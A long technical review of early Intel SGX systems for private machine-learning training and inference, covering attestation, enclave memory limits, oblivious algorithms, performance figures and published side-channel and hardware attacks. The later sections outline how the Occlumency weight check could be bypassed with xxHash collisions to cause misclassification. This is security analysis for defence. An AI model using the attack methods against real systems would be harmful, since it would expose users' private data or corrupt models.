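# Early SGX-based systems for private machine learning training and inference, 2016 to 2019

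## What an SGX enclave protects and how much memory it had

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a set of processor instructions that lets a program keep part of its memory hidden from all other software on the same computer, including the operating system. Intel introduced it with its Skylake processors. Between 2016 and 2019, four research groups used it to run machine learning without trusting the computer's owner with the data.

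A model trained on several hospitals' records of the same disease should do better than one trained on a single hospital's records, but whoever owns the machine that holds the combined records can read them. A phone user who sends a photo to a cloud service for recognition has much the same problem. Encrypting the photo in transit protects it only until it reaches the server, because an ordinary processor computes on plaintext, and whoever controls the operating system can read that plaintext in memory.

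*Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) addresses how several organisations can train one model without showing each other their datasets. *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data* (Hynes, Cheng and Song, 2018) describes Myelin, a system for clinics and banks that want to pool data, and adds a separate customer who designs the model and wants sole use of it. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) starts from commercial training services, where a customer uploads data and a company trains a model by methods it does not disclose. *Occlumency* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, MobiCom 2019) is about protecting a phone user's photo.

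The cryptographic alternatives to enclaves were homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, and secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Researchers preferred enclaves because they were faster. Hynes and colleagues estimated that cryptographic approaches slowed computation by three to four orders of magnitude, and Hunt and colleagues knew of no practical way to train a deep neural network on encrypted data.

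### Loading, attestation and keys

An enclave is a region of a program's memory that the processor hides from all other software. The operating system does much of the setup, even though it is untrusted. According to Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained*, the operating system has the processor copy the enclave's code and initial data, in 4 KB pages, from ordinary memory into a reserved area. The processor hashes the pages as they arrive. After the last page, the operating system has the processor mark the enclave as initialised. The processor then finalises the hash, which serves as the enclave's "measurement", and nothing more can be loaded this way.

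The operating system has handled every byte of that initial state, so the state cannot contain a secret. The user has to send keys and data later, after checking which code the enclave is running. Remote attestation lets a distant user make this check by providing a statement signed by the processor. The user and the enclave carry out a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each side sends one public value and both compute the same secret key. The processor signs both public values together with the measurement. The user checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, then compares the measurement with the hash of the program they expected. The user sends nothing if the hash is wrong, which happens when the server's owner has loaded an altered program, or if the signature does not match, which happens when the owner has substituted their own public value in the exchange.

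The user can then send secrets encrypted with the shared key. Costan and Devadas give the example of a cloud service that processes confidential medical images. Users upload encrypted images and send the decryption keys only to the enclave. The enclave needs to contain only the code that decrypts the images, processes them and encrypts the results. The code that receives and stores the uploads can stay outside because it handles only encrypted images.

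An enclave's data are in plaintext inside the processor chip. A hardware unit encrypts them in 64-byte lines as they leave for the memory chips. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes how this unit works. The encryption depends on the line's address and a version counter, so the same plaintext produces different ciphertext at another address or when it is written again. The unit also attaches an authentication tag to each line. If someone overwrites a line or restores an old copy, the unit detects a mismatch when the processor next reads it and locks the memory controller until the machine restarts.

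A system call, page fault or interrupt causes an enclave exit, a switch from enclave code to outside code. For a fault or an interrupt, the processor saves the contents of its registers inside the enclave and replaces them with synthetic values before the operating system's handler runs. The handler therefore finds no leftover data in the registers, although it does learn that the exit happened.

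The trusted computing base is all the hardware and code that must behave correctly for the security claim to hold. For an SGX enclave, it consists of the processor, Intel's signing keys and the code inside the enclave. Hynes and colleagues concede that trusting Intel is a strong assumption. Lee and colleagues considered ARM's TrustZone and AMD's memory encryption, which allow much more protected memory, but rejected both because the user would also have to trust the operating system.

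SGX does not prevent the machine's owner from refusing to run the enclave. Hunt and colleagues point out that it also doesn't prevent the owner from starting several copies of one enclave and redirecting messages between them, or from returning an out-of-date version of data that the enclave had saved to disk. A matching measurement shows only that the enclave contains the code the user expected, so somebody still has to read that code. In Chiron, the company wants its code to stay secret, so a sandbox confines it instead.

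### Where the 128 MB went

On processors of the period, firmware reserved 128 MB of memory for SGX at boot. Enclave pages occupied the part Intel calls the enclave page cache (EPC). Most of the rest held the encryption unit's records, and Gueron's layout shows why they took so much space.

Every 64-byte line of data needs a 56-bit version counter and a 56-bit tag. Eight counters fit into one line, as do eight tags, so 96 MB of data needs 12 MB of counters and 12 MB of tags. The counters need protection too, or an attacker could roll them back. Gueron's design adds a further counter for each line of eight, which takes 1.5 MB, and repeats this for two more levels of 192 KB and 24 KB. The last level is small enough to fit in 4 KB of storage on the chip itself, out of an attacker's reach. Gaps that keep the regions aligned take a little over 6 MB more.

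That leaves 96 MB, the figure Intel gives in its support article *Unable to Find the Size of Enclave Page Cache (EPC)*. Lee and colleagues report that about 90 MB was available in practice. The processor also has to record which enclave owns each page, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

Ninety megabytes is plenty for a program that protects a password but very little for a neural network. Lee and colleagues measured how much memory common image-recognition networks need. AlexNet, already an old and shallow design, needed about 260 MB, and VGG-16 needed roughly 1 GB. Even GoogLeNet, a light network meant for devices like smartphones, slightly exceeded the limit.

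On Linux, however, an enclave could be larger than the EPC. On Intel's developer forum, a user named Feng reported running a program with a maximum heap of 3.75 GB and asked whether all of that memory was protected. Surenthar Selvaraj of Intel replied that it was, through EPC paging. When the EPC fills up, the operating system picks a page to evict, and the processor encrypts it before it goes to ordinary memory. When the enclave next accesses that page, the processor brings it back, decrypts it and checks that it is the latest version. Each eviction and reload takes time, and a network that reads hundreds of megabytes of weights for each photo causes many of them.

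The Windows kernel did not support this kind of paging, so an enclave on Windows could not be larger than the EPC. Lee and colleagues could not run their test networks on Windows until they redesigned how the enclave used memory.

Reserving more memory did not solve the problem either. Gueron's design allowed a 256 MB region, but Selvaraj gave 128 MB as the most that Intel supported on Skylake. Hunt and colleagues also note that ordinary programs cannot use memory that the firmware has set aside for enclaves. Intel has since switched to a different encryption scheme that allows up to 1 TB, but the change came too late for these four systems.

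### What the operating system still sees

The encryption unit hides the contents of memory but not the addresses. Gueron acknowledges that someone who can watch the memory chips learns when the processor writes a line and to which address, and that the design did not aim to prevent this kind of traffic analysis. A side channel leaks information through how a computation behaves rather than through its output. The addresses a program accesses are one side channel, and its timing is another. The access trace is the sequence of memory, disk and network accesses that an observer outside the enclave can record.

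A malicious operating system can track which memory pages an enclave uses without watching the memory chips. SGX leaves it in control of the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations, so that it can still manage memory. *Controlled-Channel Attacks*, by Xu, Cui and Peinado, described in 2015 how an attacker could exploit this control. The attacker marks a page as inaccessible. When the enclave touches it, a page fault forces an exit, and the processor reports the page's number but not the position within it. The attacker records the number, makes the page accessible again, blocks the previous one and resumes the enclave. Repeating this many times produces an ordered list of the pages the program visited.

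Xu and colleagues give a toy example of a function that calls one routine to greet men and another to greet women. If the routines are on different pages, a single page fault reveals the user's sex. Real programs pack many routines into one page, so Xu and colleagues also looked at the immediately preceding faults and found that a sequence of two or three pages was usually enough to identify the routine called.

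They then tried the attack on software in everyday use. FreeType, a library that draws text, executes different drawing commands for each letter. The attackers rendered every character in advance and selected a few code pages where the number of faults differed for each character. They then had the protected program render the 39,719 words of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, and recovered the file exactly in all ten runs. From a spell checker they recovered about 89 per cent of the words. A JPEG decoder leaked information because, to save time, it skips most of the arithmetic for rows and columns of a block that have no detail. The number of faults therefore showed how much detail each block of 8 by 8 pixels had, and the attackers used these counts to draw recognisable outlines of the pictures.

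None of this ran on SGX hardware, which was not yet on sale. Xu and colleagues used a prototype of Haven, a research system for running unmodified Windows programs in enclaves, on an older Haswell processor. Their running times (the attack increased the time to render the book from 5.2 to 19.3 seconds) are therefore a poor guide to performance on a real enclave. The leak still applies to SGX, because it depends only on the operating system's control of the page tables and on faults that include page numbers, both of which are part of how SGX works. Suppressing the faults would not stop the leak, because address translation has other side effects that reveal which pages a program has used. Hähnel, Cui and Peinado later presented two more channels in *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems*.

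How serious these side-channel leaks are depends on what SGX is expected to do. Costan and Devadas concluded that a security-conscious developer could not in good conscience rely on it for secure remote computation. Xu and colleagues thought its side-channel protections were adequate for the small security programs Intel had in mind, whose developers could be expected to handle the remaining leaks in software. Machine-learning libraries are large and were not written to prevent such leaks, so each of the four groups had to decide how much of the leakage to address.

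### Four threat models

| System | Who supplies the data | Who supplies the model | What stays secret, and from whom | Side channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohrimenko and colleagues | Several organisations | The same organisations, which agree on a public algorithm | Each dataset, from the other organisations and the machine's owner | Access traces in scope; timing and power out of scope |
| Chiron | One customer | The service provider | Training data and queries, from the provider; model design, from the customer | Acknowledged by the authors, not closed |
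| Myelin | Several data providers | A separate customer | Data, from the customer and the machine's owner; trained parameters, from everyone except the customer | In scope; the authors claim obliviousness |
| Occlumency | A phone user | An app developer, who uses a public model | Photo, intermediate values and result, from the cloud operator | Out of scope |

Ohrimenko and colleagues addressed the problem with data-oblivious algorithms, whose access trace depends only on agreed public values such as input size. Hunt and colleagues explain that Chiron could not use this remedy, because users can rely on obliviousness only if they can inspect the code, and Chiron is designed to let the provider keep that code secret. They call the page-level attacks a serious risk and hope that hardware vendors will mitigate them.

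Myelin's claim is broader than Chiron's, but Hynes and colleagues assume that the processor's registers and caches cannot be observed from outside. Hunt and colleagues, however, writing in the same year, list cache attacks among those that work against enclaves.

Lee and colleagues set side channels aside as a problem that other work can prevent. They also argue that an observer can infer little from the pattern of memory use during inference, because it depends on the network's architecture and not on the user's photo. This is right for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work, but less clearly right for the other operations. Hynes and colleagues thought it necessary to replace max-pooling, which keeps the largest value from each small patch of an image, because ordinary implementations behave differently for different data. The JPEG decoder shows a similar risk, since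 one time-saving shortcut in it leaked pictures.

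## Proofs that memory accesses reveal nothing about the data

Of the four groups, Ohrimenko and colleagues went furthest in addressing this leakage. They rewrote five machine-learning methods and proved that the access trace of each new version reveals nothing about the data. The observer in their proofs controls the operating system and can follow memory accesses down to one 64-byte cache line, the unit in which the processor fetches data, but cannot see the registers, the few storage slots inside the processor that instructions work on directly.

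### A trace that anyone could fake

An algorithm is data-oblivious if someone who has never seen the data could fake the algorithm's memory access trace. The proof describes a simulator, a program that receives only the public parameters, such as the number of records and the number of training iterations, plus the algorithm's result if that is revealed. The simulator must produce a trace that nobody can distinguish from the real one. The observer then learns nothing from the real trace beyond these inputs, because the observer could have run the simulator instead.

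For an algorithm that uses no randomness, this means all inputs of the same size produce the same trace. An algorithm that shuffles its data produces a different trace on each run, so the simulator has to match the distribution of traces.

What these proofs guarantee depends on what counts as public. If training stops as soon as the error is small enough, the length of the trace reveals the number of iterations. The designer then has to fix that number in advance or accept that the observer will learn it.

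### Building blocks

The simplest case is finding the larger of two integers:

```
ordinary:    if (x > y) return x; else return y;

oblivious:   flag = greater(x, y)        // 1 if x > y, otherwise 0
             return select(flag, x, y)   // conditional move
```

The ordinary version of a comparison between two numbers runs different instructions depending on which is larger, and the addresses of those instructions can reveal the result. The oblivious version loads both numbers into registers, compares them there, and then uses a conditional move, a processor instruction that copies one register to another only if a condition holds. The same instructions run and the same memory addresses appear in the trace whichever number is larger.

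Reading entry *i* of an array directly would reveal which cache line holds it, so the oblivious lookup scans the whole array and uses a conditional move to keep the wanted entry. One read per cache line is enough, because the observer cannot see positions within a line. An array of 1,600 four-byte numbers fills 100 lines, so a lookup takes 100 reads instead of one.

An ordinary sorting program chooses its next step based on earlier comparisons, so its memory accesses leak the order of the data. Batcher's sorting network fixes every comparison beforehand. For four numbers, it compares positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. Each time, it writes the smaller number to the earlier position and the larger to the later one, even if they were already in order. Sorting *n* items this way takes O(*n* (log *n*)²) steps. For a million records, that is about 100 million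 comparisons, compared with about 20 million for an ordinary merge sort. The network can also shuffle records obliviously by attaching a random number to each one and sorting by it.

### Four easier algorithms

A linear support vector machine separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, using a vector of weights. Each training step corrects the weights using only the records they misclassify or classify by too small a margin, adding a multiple of *yx* for each such record *x* with label *y*. Skipping the other records would let the observer see which ones were easy to classify. The oblivious version therefore uses a conditional move to set *y* to 0 for these other records, then performs the same arithmetic on every record, so that they add nothing to the weights.

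The usual algorithm also samples records at random, so an observer could see which stored records, and therefore whose, each step used. Ohrimenko and colleagues instead shuffle the records obliviously and read them in order.

The k-means algorithm groups records into *k* clusters by repeatedly assigning each record to the nearest cluster centre and then moving each centre to the average of its records. If the algorithm added a record only to its own cluster's running total, the memory access would reveal which cluster the record belongs to. The oblivious version updates all *k* totals for every record, and all but one of these are dummy updates that change nothing.

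The path a record takes through a decision tree leaks information about the record, because each node tests one of its features and sends it left or right. Ohrimenko and colleagues make one oblivious lookup in each layer of the tree, so the memory trace is the same whichever path the record follows.

Neural networks needed the fewest changes, because the matrix multiplications that dominate them are already oblivious. One exception is label encoding, which turns a label such as 7 into a row of zeros with a single 1 in the seventh place. Writing only to that place would reveal the label, so the oblivious version writes to every place. The other is activation functions that use a different formula for each range of inputs, where conditional moves replace the branches.

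### Hiding who rated what

Matrix factorization, a method for recommending things such as films, was much harder to make oblivious. It represents each user and each film by a short vector, called a profile, and predicts a user's rating of a film as the inner product of the two profiles. For each known rating *r* of film *j* by user *i*, the training program computes the error *r* − *u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ and adjusts both profiles to reduce it.

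To process user *i*'s rating of film *j*, the training code has to fetch the user's vector *u*ᵢ and the film's vector *v*ⱼ from memory. Their addresses reveal that user *i* rated film *j*, even though the rating stays encrypted. After a full pass over the data, an observer has a complete list of who rated what, which is probably the most sensitive part of the data.

One remedy would be to process every pair of user and film, with dummy work for pairs with no rating. With 1,000 users, 1,700 films and 100,000 ratings, that means processing 1.7 million pairs, 17 times as many as have ratings, and the ratio gets worse as the catalogue grows.

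Ohrimenko and colleagues instead arrange the records so that the program can read them in sequence. Each profile appears once for every rating it is involved in, so a user with four ratings needs four copies. The program must then reduce these copies to a single profile per user without revealing how many each user had.

Their example has three users with six ratings between them: (a,4), (b,1), (c,1). The average is two ratings per user, so they divide the sequence into chunks of two. Simply writing out the copies in order gives

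a, a | a, a | b, c

The middle chunk contains nobody new and the last contains two new users. A program collecting one profile per user would have to take none from one chunk and two from another, which would show that somebody had rated much more than average. Their algorithm produces this expansion instead:

a, a | b, a | c, a

The program can now collect exactly one profile from each chunk, first a, then b, then c. It selects each profile with conditional moves, so the observer sees the same reads and one output per chunk no matter how the ratings are distributed.

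This is called equal interleaving. It works for other counts too, because a user with fewer ratings than average leaves space in a chunk for the extra copies of users with more ratings. The same method works for the films.

Collecting the profiles takes one pass over the copies, so the time is proportional to the number of ratings, *M*. Extracting them with a sorting network would take O(*M* (log *M*)²) steps. Both take far less time than processing every pair when most users have rated only a few films.

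### From the proof to the running program

A proof about an algorithm doesn't rule out mistakes in the code that implements it. Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore ran their programs under Pin, an Intel tool that can record each instruction and memory address as a program runs, and compared the traces for different inputs. The traces differed at first because of implementation errors, but were uniform once the researchers fixed these. The check covers only the inputs they tried.

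The proofs do not cover timing or power consumption. Two runs can access the same addresses in the same order and still take different amounts of time. For example, Hynes and colleagues note that processors need extra cycles for "subnormal" numbers, which are extremely close to zero, so timing an operation can expose such a value. Myelin adds a small random number to the data and parameters to keep them out of that range.

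The proofs also do not limit what the finished model reveals. As Hynes and colleagues point out, a training algorithm could copy a record into the model's parameters. It could do so with a uniform access trace. Myelin addresses this separately by adding noise during training.

Ohrimenko and colleagues also left open how to make max-pooling oblivious. Finding the maximum of a patch is easy with the building blocks above, but training also has to send a correction back to the position that held the maximum, and that position depends on the image. Hynes and colleagues report that Myelin uses an oblivious variant of max-pooling. They also have the enclave request a fixed-size chunk from every data provider at each iteration, so that network traffic doesn't depend on the data. They describe these measures but don't prove that they are oblivious.

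### Reading an image's class from its trace

*PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) showed that a neural network's few data-dependent steps can reveal useful information. Its attack predicts the class a network assigns to an encrypted image. The attack doesn't reconstruct the image, but for a medical scan the class could be the diagnosis.

The leak comes from ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The Torch library's code writes a zero only when the number is at or below the threshold, so the memory access trace shows which artificial neurons are active. In a network's last layers, images of the same class tend to activate the same neurons.

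The attacker runs the server and signs up as an ordinary user. They submit their own images, record the trace for each, and receive the network's answer. They then train a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict the answer from the trace. When somebody else submits an encrypted image, the attacker feeds its trace to this classifier. They don't need the network's weights or any knowledge of what each neuron represents.

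| Images | Network's own accuracy | Attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photos) | 79% | 71% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The attacker needed 10,000 of their own images to reach these figures, although far fewer were enough to do well on the digits.

Grover and colleagues describe this as a worst case, because the attacker sees the entire address trace. They also show how an operating system could get the same information from page faults, by leaving the enclave so little memory that only one side of the branch causes a fault. They don't give a separate accuracy for the page-fault attack.

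Lee and colleagues argue that memory use in Occlumency does not depend on the user's data, which is true of the amount of memory but not of every address. Grover and colleagues name Caffe, the library Occlumency is built on, among those that commonly implement ReLU with a branch, though they ran their attack only on Torch. Later in their paper, Lee and colleagues cite this attack as evidence that access patterns can expose sensitive data, and they leave a defence to future work.

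Grover and colleagues also used the conditional move as the remedy, but they automated it. They noticed that the data-dependent branches in neural-network code nearly always either assign a value or do nothing. Fifteen of Torch's 18 activation functions fit this pattern, as do max-pooling and the final step of picking the most likely class. Their tool searches the library's source code for branches that depend on private data and rewrites them. This covers max-pooling when a trained network classifies images, but they did not attempt training.

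The evaluation ran 11 networks on a real SGX processor. Removing the leaks added about 1 per cent to the running time on average. The full system was 17.18 per cent slower than the native baseline, mostly because the larger networks did not fit in the 90 MB of protected memory (the EPC) and had to be paged in and out. AlexNet had the largest slowdown, at 90.4 per cent. Five networks that fitted in the EPC ran faster inside the enclave than outside, because Intel's SGX toolkit had a more efficient memory allocator. Hiding the access pattern therefore slowed neural-network inference much less than running out of protected memory did.

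Grover and colleagues do not prove obliviousness either, and they acknowledge that their tool could miss a branch, such as one in hand-written assembly code. They used Pin to compare traces for every network and every image in their datasets, and found no differences after the rewriting.

### Attacks on the hardware

The proofs of Ohrimenko and colleagues assume that memory addresses leak but that the processor keeps the data secret. The assumption about addresses is realistic. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues described an attacker with physical access who reads addresses from the unencrypted address lines between processor and memory. This attacker sees only the requests that miss the processor's caches. A data-oblivious program protects against this attack because even the full trace of addresses would reveal nothing about the data.

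A proof that memory accesses reveal nothing about the data does not protect against an attacker who can read the data directly. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) exploited a flaw in how Intel processors execute instructions ahead of time, and read an enclave's plaintext from the processor's cache. The attack ran entirely in software and did not depend on any weakness in the enclave's code. It also extracted remote attestation keys, which affected millions of devices. With such a key, an attacker can sign a statement that a trustworthy enclave is running when there is none, and the user will send their secrets to the attacker.

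More recent attacks exploit a change Intel made when it moved SGX to large servers. The newer encryption lacks the version counters in Gueron's design, so the same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

The Hacker News (2025) reported on WireTap, an attack that uses this property. The attacker places an interposer between the processor and a memory module to observe the encrypted data passing between them. The researchers extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's system still rated as fully trusted. In Battering RAM, another attack from the same autumn, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used an interposer that cost less than 50 euros. Both attacks applied to servers with DDR4 memory. The WireTap team then extended its work to the newer DDR5 memory with an attack called TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues,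 2026) discusses the attack in the context of enclaves moving from PC hardware to server processors.

Intel does not consider this a failure of SGX. Its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) replies that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. That seems right for the four machine-learning systems, since the untrusted party owns the server.

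Repeating ciphertext would also undermine data-oblivious code, because the definition of obliviousness covers only the addresses and relies on the encryption to hide everything else. A dummy update to a cluster centre, for example, writes the old value back. The older encryption makes that write look like any other, but the newer encryption produces the same ciphertext again, so somebody watching the data lines could tell a dummy update from a real one even though the addresses are identical.

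*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that makes writes to memory disappear. The processor later reads the old data and accepts it as current, because the encryption in server versions of SGX cannot detect that it is out of date. The paper demonstrated an attestation forgery on Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, but not on SGX.

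TDX is also Intel's chosen replacement for SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reported in October that the Xeon 7 will be the last processor to include SGX.

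## Running times measured inside real enclaves

Ohrimenko and colleagues also timed their programs on a real SGX processor, a quad-core Skylake chip in a machine with 8 GB of RAM, and averaged five runs. The native baseline processed unencrypted data without an enclave. A second version read encrypted data and processed it inside an enclave, but its memory accesses depended on the data. A third version was also data-oblivious, which removed that dependence. The table gives running times as multiples of the native baseline.

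| Algorithm | Enclave and encryption | With obliviousness added |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| k-means | 1.91 | 2.99 |
| Decision trees | 1.22 | 31.1 |
| Matrix factorization | 1.07 | 115 |

The enclave and the encryption added little running time, except for k-means. K-means does so little arithmetic on each record that decrypting the record probably takes about as long.

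The 90 MB limit hardly affected these figures because the programs streamed their data and so needed little EPC paging, however large the dataset. The encrypted records stayed outside the enclave, which copied in a small batch, decrypted it, updated the model and reused the space for the next batch. Only the model had to stay in protected memory between batches, and for k-means the model is only a few cluster centres.

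Making algorithms oblivious, so that their memory accesses don't depend on the data, slowed them by anything from almost nothing to a factor of about 100, depending on how irregular those accesses were. Neural networks and support vector machines already read memory in a mostly fixed order, so they needed few changes. Decision trees and matrix factorization access addresses that depend on the data, and replacing those accesses with array scans, sorting and sequential passes slowed them much more.

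The neural network's overhead is small, although the paper reports it inconsistently, as under 0.3 per cent in the text and as 1 and 3 per cent in the table.

Despite a slowdown by a factor of 115, the oblivious matrix factorization took only 49 seconds on 100,000 film ratings. Ohrimenko and colleagues compare this with two systems based on secure multi-party computation. GraphSC, which Nayak and colleagues presented in 2015, took 13 hours to process a million ratings on a cluster of machines. An earlier system by Nikolaenko and colleagues took about 3 hours for 16,000 ratings. The time per rating was therefore about half a millisecond for the enclave, 47 milliseconds for GraphSC and 0.7 seconds for the earlier system. This comparison is crude, since the machines and the number of training passes may differ, but a gap of 100 to 1,400 times is too large for those differences to explain. Unlike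 the enclave, the cryptographic systems don't require anyone to trust Intel.

### Fitting an image model into 90 MB

Streaming the data does not help when the model is too big for the enclave. Lee and colleagues encountered this problem with Occlumency. They ported the Caffe library into an enclave on a desktop with a Core i7-7700 processor and 16 GB of RAM, then ran eight image-recognition models: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, three sizes of ResNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and YOLO.

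Without further changes, inference in the enclave was 6.4 times slower than the native baseline. Accessing protected memory is slower than accessing ordinary memory, but paging slowed inference more, because the VGG models need about 1 GB, which is more than fits in protected memory.

Occlumency keeps the photo secret but leaves the weights unencrypted in ordinary memory, because many app developers use public, pre-trained models. The enclave copies in the weights for one layer at a time, uses them and overwrites them. This avoids the encryption that paging requires. It also lets the program fetch weights just before it needs them, whereas the operating system manages pages without information about the network and may evict one that the next layer is about to use.

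Occlumency loads the weights into a ring buffer, a fixed region of memory that the program fills and empties in rotation. One thread copies weights in, another checks their hash against a value stored in the enclave, and a third runs the network on weights that have passed the check. Running the three threads in parallel cut the time per image by 17.5 per cent on average. Some layers are too big for the buffer. In VGG-16, three fully connected layers account for 483 MB of the 540 MB of weights. Occlumency splits such layers into blocks along the rows and columns of their matrices and multiplies one block at a time.

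The enclave also has to hold the feature maps, the intermediate results that each layer passes on. Keeping all of VGG-16's feature maps would take about 60 MB. Occlumency counts in advance how many later layers will use each feature map and frees its memory after the last of them finishes. In a simple chain of layers, that happens as soon as the next layer finishes. ResNet and GoogLeNet reuse some feature maps in later layers, so those have to stay in memory longer.

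### Partitioned convolution

Caffe's method of computing convolutions used the most memory. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Doing this directly is slow because it takes many small multiplications. Caffe instead uses convolution lowering, which copies the patch of values under each kernel position into a row of one large matrix, then performs a single matrix multiplication, for which highly optimised libraries exist. Neighbouring patches overlap, so with a 3 by 3 kernel Caffe copies most values nine times.

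The second convolutional layer of VGG-16, conv1_2, shows how much memory this takes. Its input has 224 by 224 positions with 64 values, or channels, at each one, and every value takes 4 bytes:

```
224 × 224 × 64 × 9 × 4 bytes = 115.6 million bytes, or about 116 MB
```

One temporary matrix is therefore larger than the whole EPC.

Occlumency's partitioned convolution builds only part of this matrix at a time. If *I* is the lowered input and *K* the matrix of kernel weights, the program cuts *I* into groups of columns and *K* into matching groups of rows. The output is then a sum of smaller products:

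*O* = *I*₁*K*₁ + *I*₂*K*₂ + … + *I*ₙ*K*ₙ

The program builds *I*₁, multiplies it by *K*₁ and keeps the result. It then builds *I*₂ in the same memory, multiplies it by *K*₂ and adds the product to the stored result, and so on. The final answer is the same as before, apart from rounding.

Occlumency doubles the number of parts until each takes less than 32 MB. For conv1_2, two parts would take 58 MB each, so it uses four of about 29 MB, each covering 16 of the 64 channels. The layer's input and output need another 26 MB, which leaves about 30 MB of the enclave's 85 MB heap for weights and everything else. Later layers have smaller feature maps, so the ring buffer can grow.

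Lee and colleagues also considered MEC, an existing technique that lowers the input in one direction only. MEC reduces memory use by a fixed factor, which is 3 for VGG-16, so conv1_2 would still need about 40 MB. In the later layers, where memory is no longer scarce, it would add computation for no benefit.

### Occlumency's results

Occlumency was 3.6 times faster on average than the unmodified version with paging. GoogLeNet ran only 1.9 times faster, because its memory use barely exceeded the enclave's protected memory limit.

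Occlumency was 72 per cent slower on average than the native baseline. GoogLeNet was 22 per cent slower, while AlexNet and the two VGG models, which have large fully connected layers, were 79 to 113 per cent slower. Much of the remaining slowdown comes from copying weights. When Lee and colleagues let the enclave read weights directly from ordinary memory, adding a hash check slowed inference by 2 to 4 per cent. Copying the weights into the enclave before checking them was 27 per cent slower on average, and 79 per cent slower for AlexNet.

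Later in 2019, Narra, Lin and colleagues separately measured the VGG models in *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*. VGG-16 ran 18.3 times slower than on an ordinary processor when they loaded all the weights into the enclave beforehand, and 6.4 times slower when they loaded weights as needed. Loading on demand made it nearly three times faster, roughly in line with Occlumency's gain. But the remaining slowdown was still much larger than Occlumency's, so 72 per cent should not be taken as the general slowdown for large models in SGX enclaves of that period. In *Secure MLaaS with Temper*, Li, Li and Gao (2023) split models across several enclaves to reduce paging, and kept running times within 2.1 times native.

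The native baseline was slow because it ran on a processor rather than a graphics card (GPU). Lee and colleagues also ran the models without protection on an Nvidia Tesla P100 GPU, which was about 18 times faster than Occlumency for GoogLeNet and the ResNets, and about 125 times faster for AlexNet and the VGG models. Part of this advantage may come from batching, since the GPU could process up to 64 images together and Occlumency had too little memory to do the same.

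In 2019, the realistic alternative for keeping a photo private was to run the model on the phone. Occlumency was on average twice as fast as running the model on a Pixel 3 XL, including the time to send the photo over Wi-Fi. It also used less battery power on the older Pixel XL for every model except AlexNet, which needs so little computation that sending the photo used more energy than running the model on the phone.

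### The integrity check

The cloud operator can change weights that are kept in ordinary memory. Lee and colleagues considered three attacks. In the first, the operator corrupts the weights before inference. In the second, the operator changes them after the enclave has checked their hash. In the third, the operator does the same and then restores the original weights to hide the evidence. Occlumency copies the weights into the enclave before hashing them, so the weights it checks are the ones it uses. Lee and colleagues conclude that it always detects all three attacks.

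The copying closes the gap between checking the weights and using them. But the claim also requires that an attacker can't find altered weights with the same hash, and Occlumency uses xxHash, which Lee and colleagues describe as non-cryptographic. Such hash functions are good at catching accidental errors but aren't designed to resist the deliberate tampering that the threat model assumes.

An attacker can easily change data without changing its hash under the standard 32-bit and 64-bit versions of xxHash. These versions read the data in short words and mix each word into a running total by multiplying, adding and rotating bits, all of which can be reversed. An attacker can therefore change a weight, then calculate the value that a later word must have to restore the running total, which leaves the final hash the same. The attacker can work out the running total at every step because the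 model is public. Lee and colleagues do not mention starting the hash from a secret value, which would make this attack harder.

The correcting word replaces one or two other weights with values the attacker can't choose freely, and a very large value could ruin the network's output. But the attacker can make tiny changes elsewhere and recalculate until the values are harmless. They could then make the network misclassify certain photos. They might also be able to choose weights that make the data-dependent ReLU branches found by Grover and colleagues reveal more about the photo, which would threaten privacy as well as correctness.

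The claim would hold with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights with the same hash. However, Occlumency rehashes all the weights for every photo, and a processor like the i7-7700, which has no special instructions for SHA-256, hashes only a few hundred megabytes per second on one core. Hashing VGG-16's 540 MB could take more than a second, which would probably make it the slowest stage of the pipeline.

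A faster design would check the weights with SHA-256 once, when the enclave starts, and give each block an authentication tag computed with a key that never leaves the enclave. An attacker without the key could not produce a valid tag for altered weights. AES-GCM is a standard encryption method that produces such tags. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that one core of a recent server processor handles about 13.9 GB per second with AES-GCM. At that rate, 540 MB would take about 40 milliseconds. The i7-7700 would need longer, but a sound check might not have ruined Occlumency's performance. Still, the published 72 per cent is the overhead of a check that a determined attacker could get around.

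### Enclave memory after 2019

Lee and colleagues thought Intel might raise the protected memory limit to 256 MB, but considered a large increase unlikely because SGX was meant for small, trusted parts of programs and memory reserved for enclaves is unavailable to everything else on the server. They concluded that Occlumency would remain useful.

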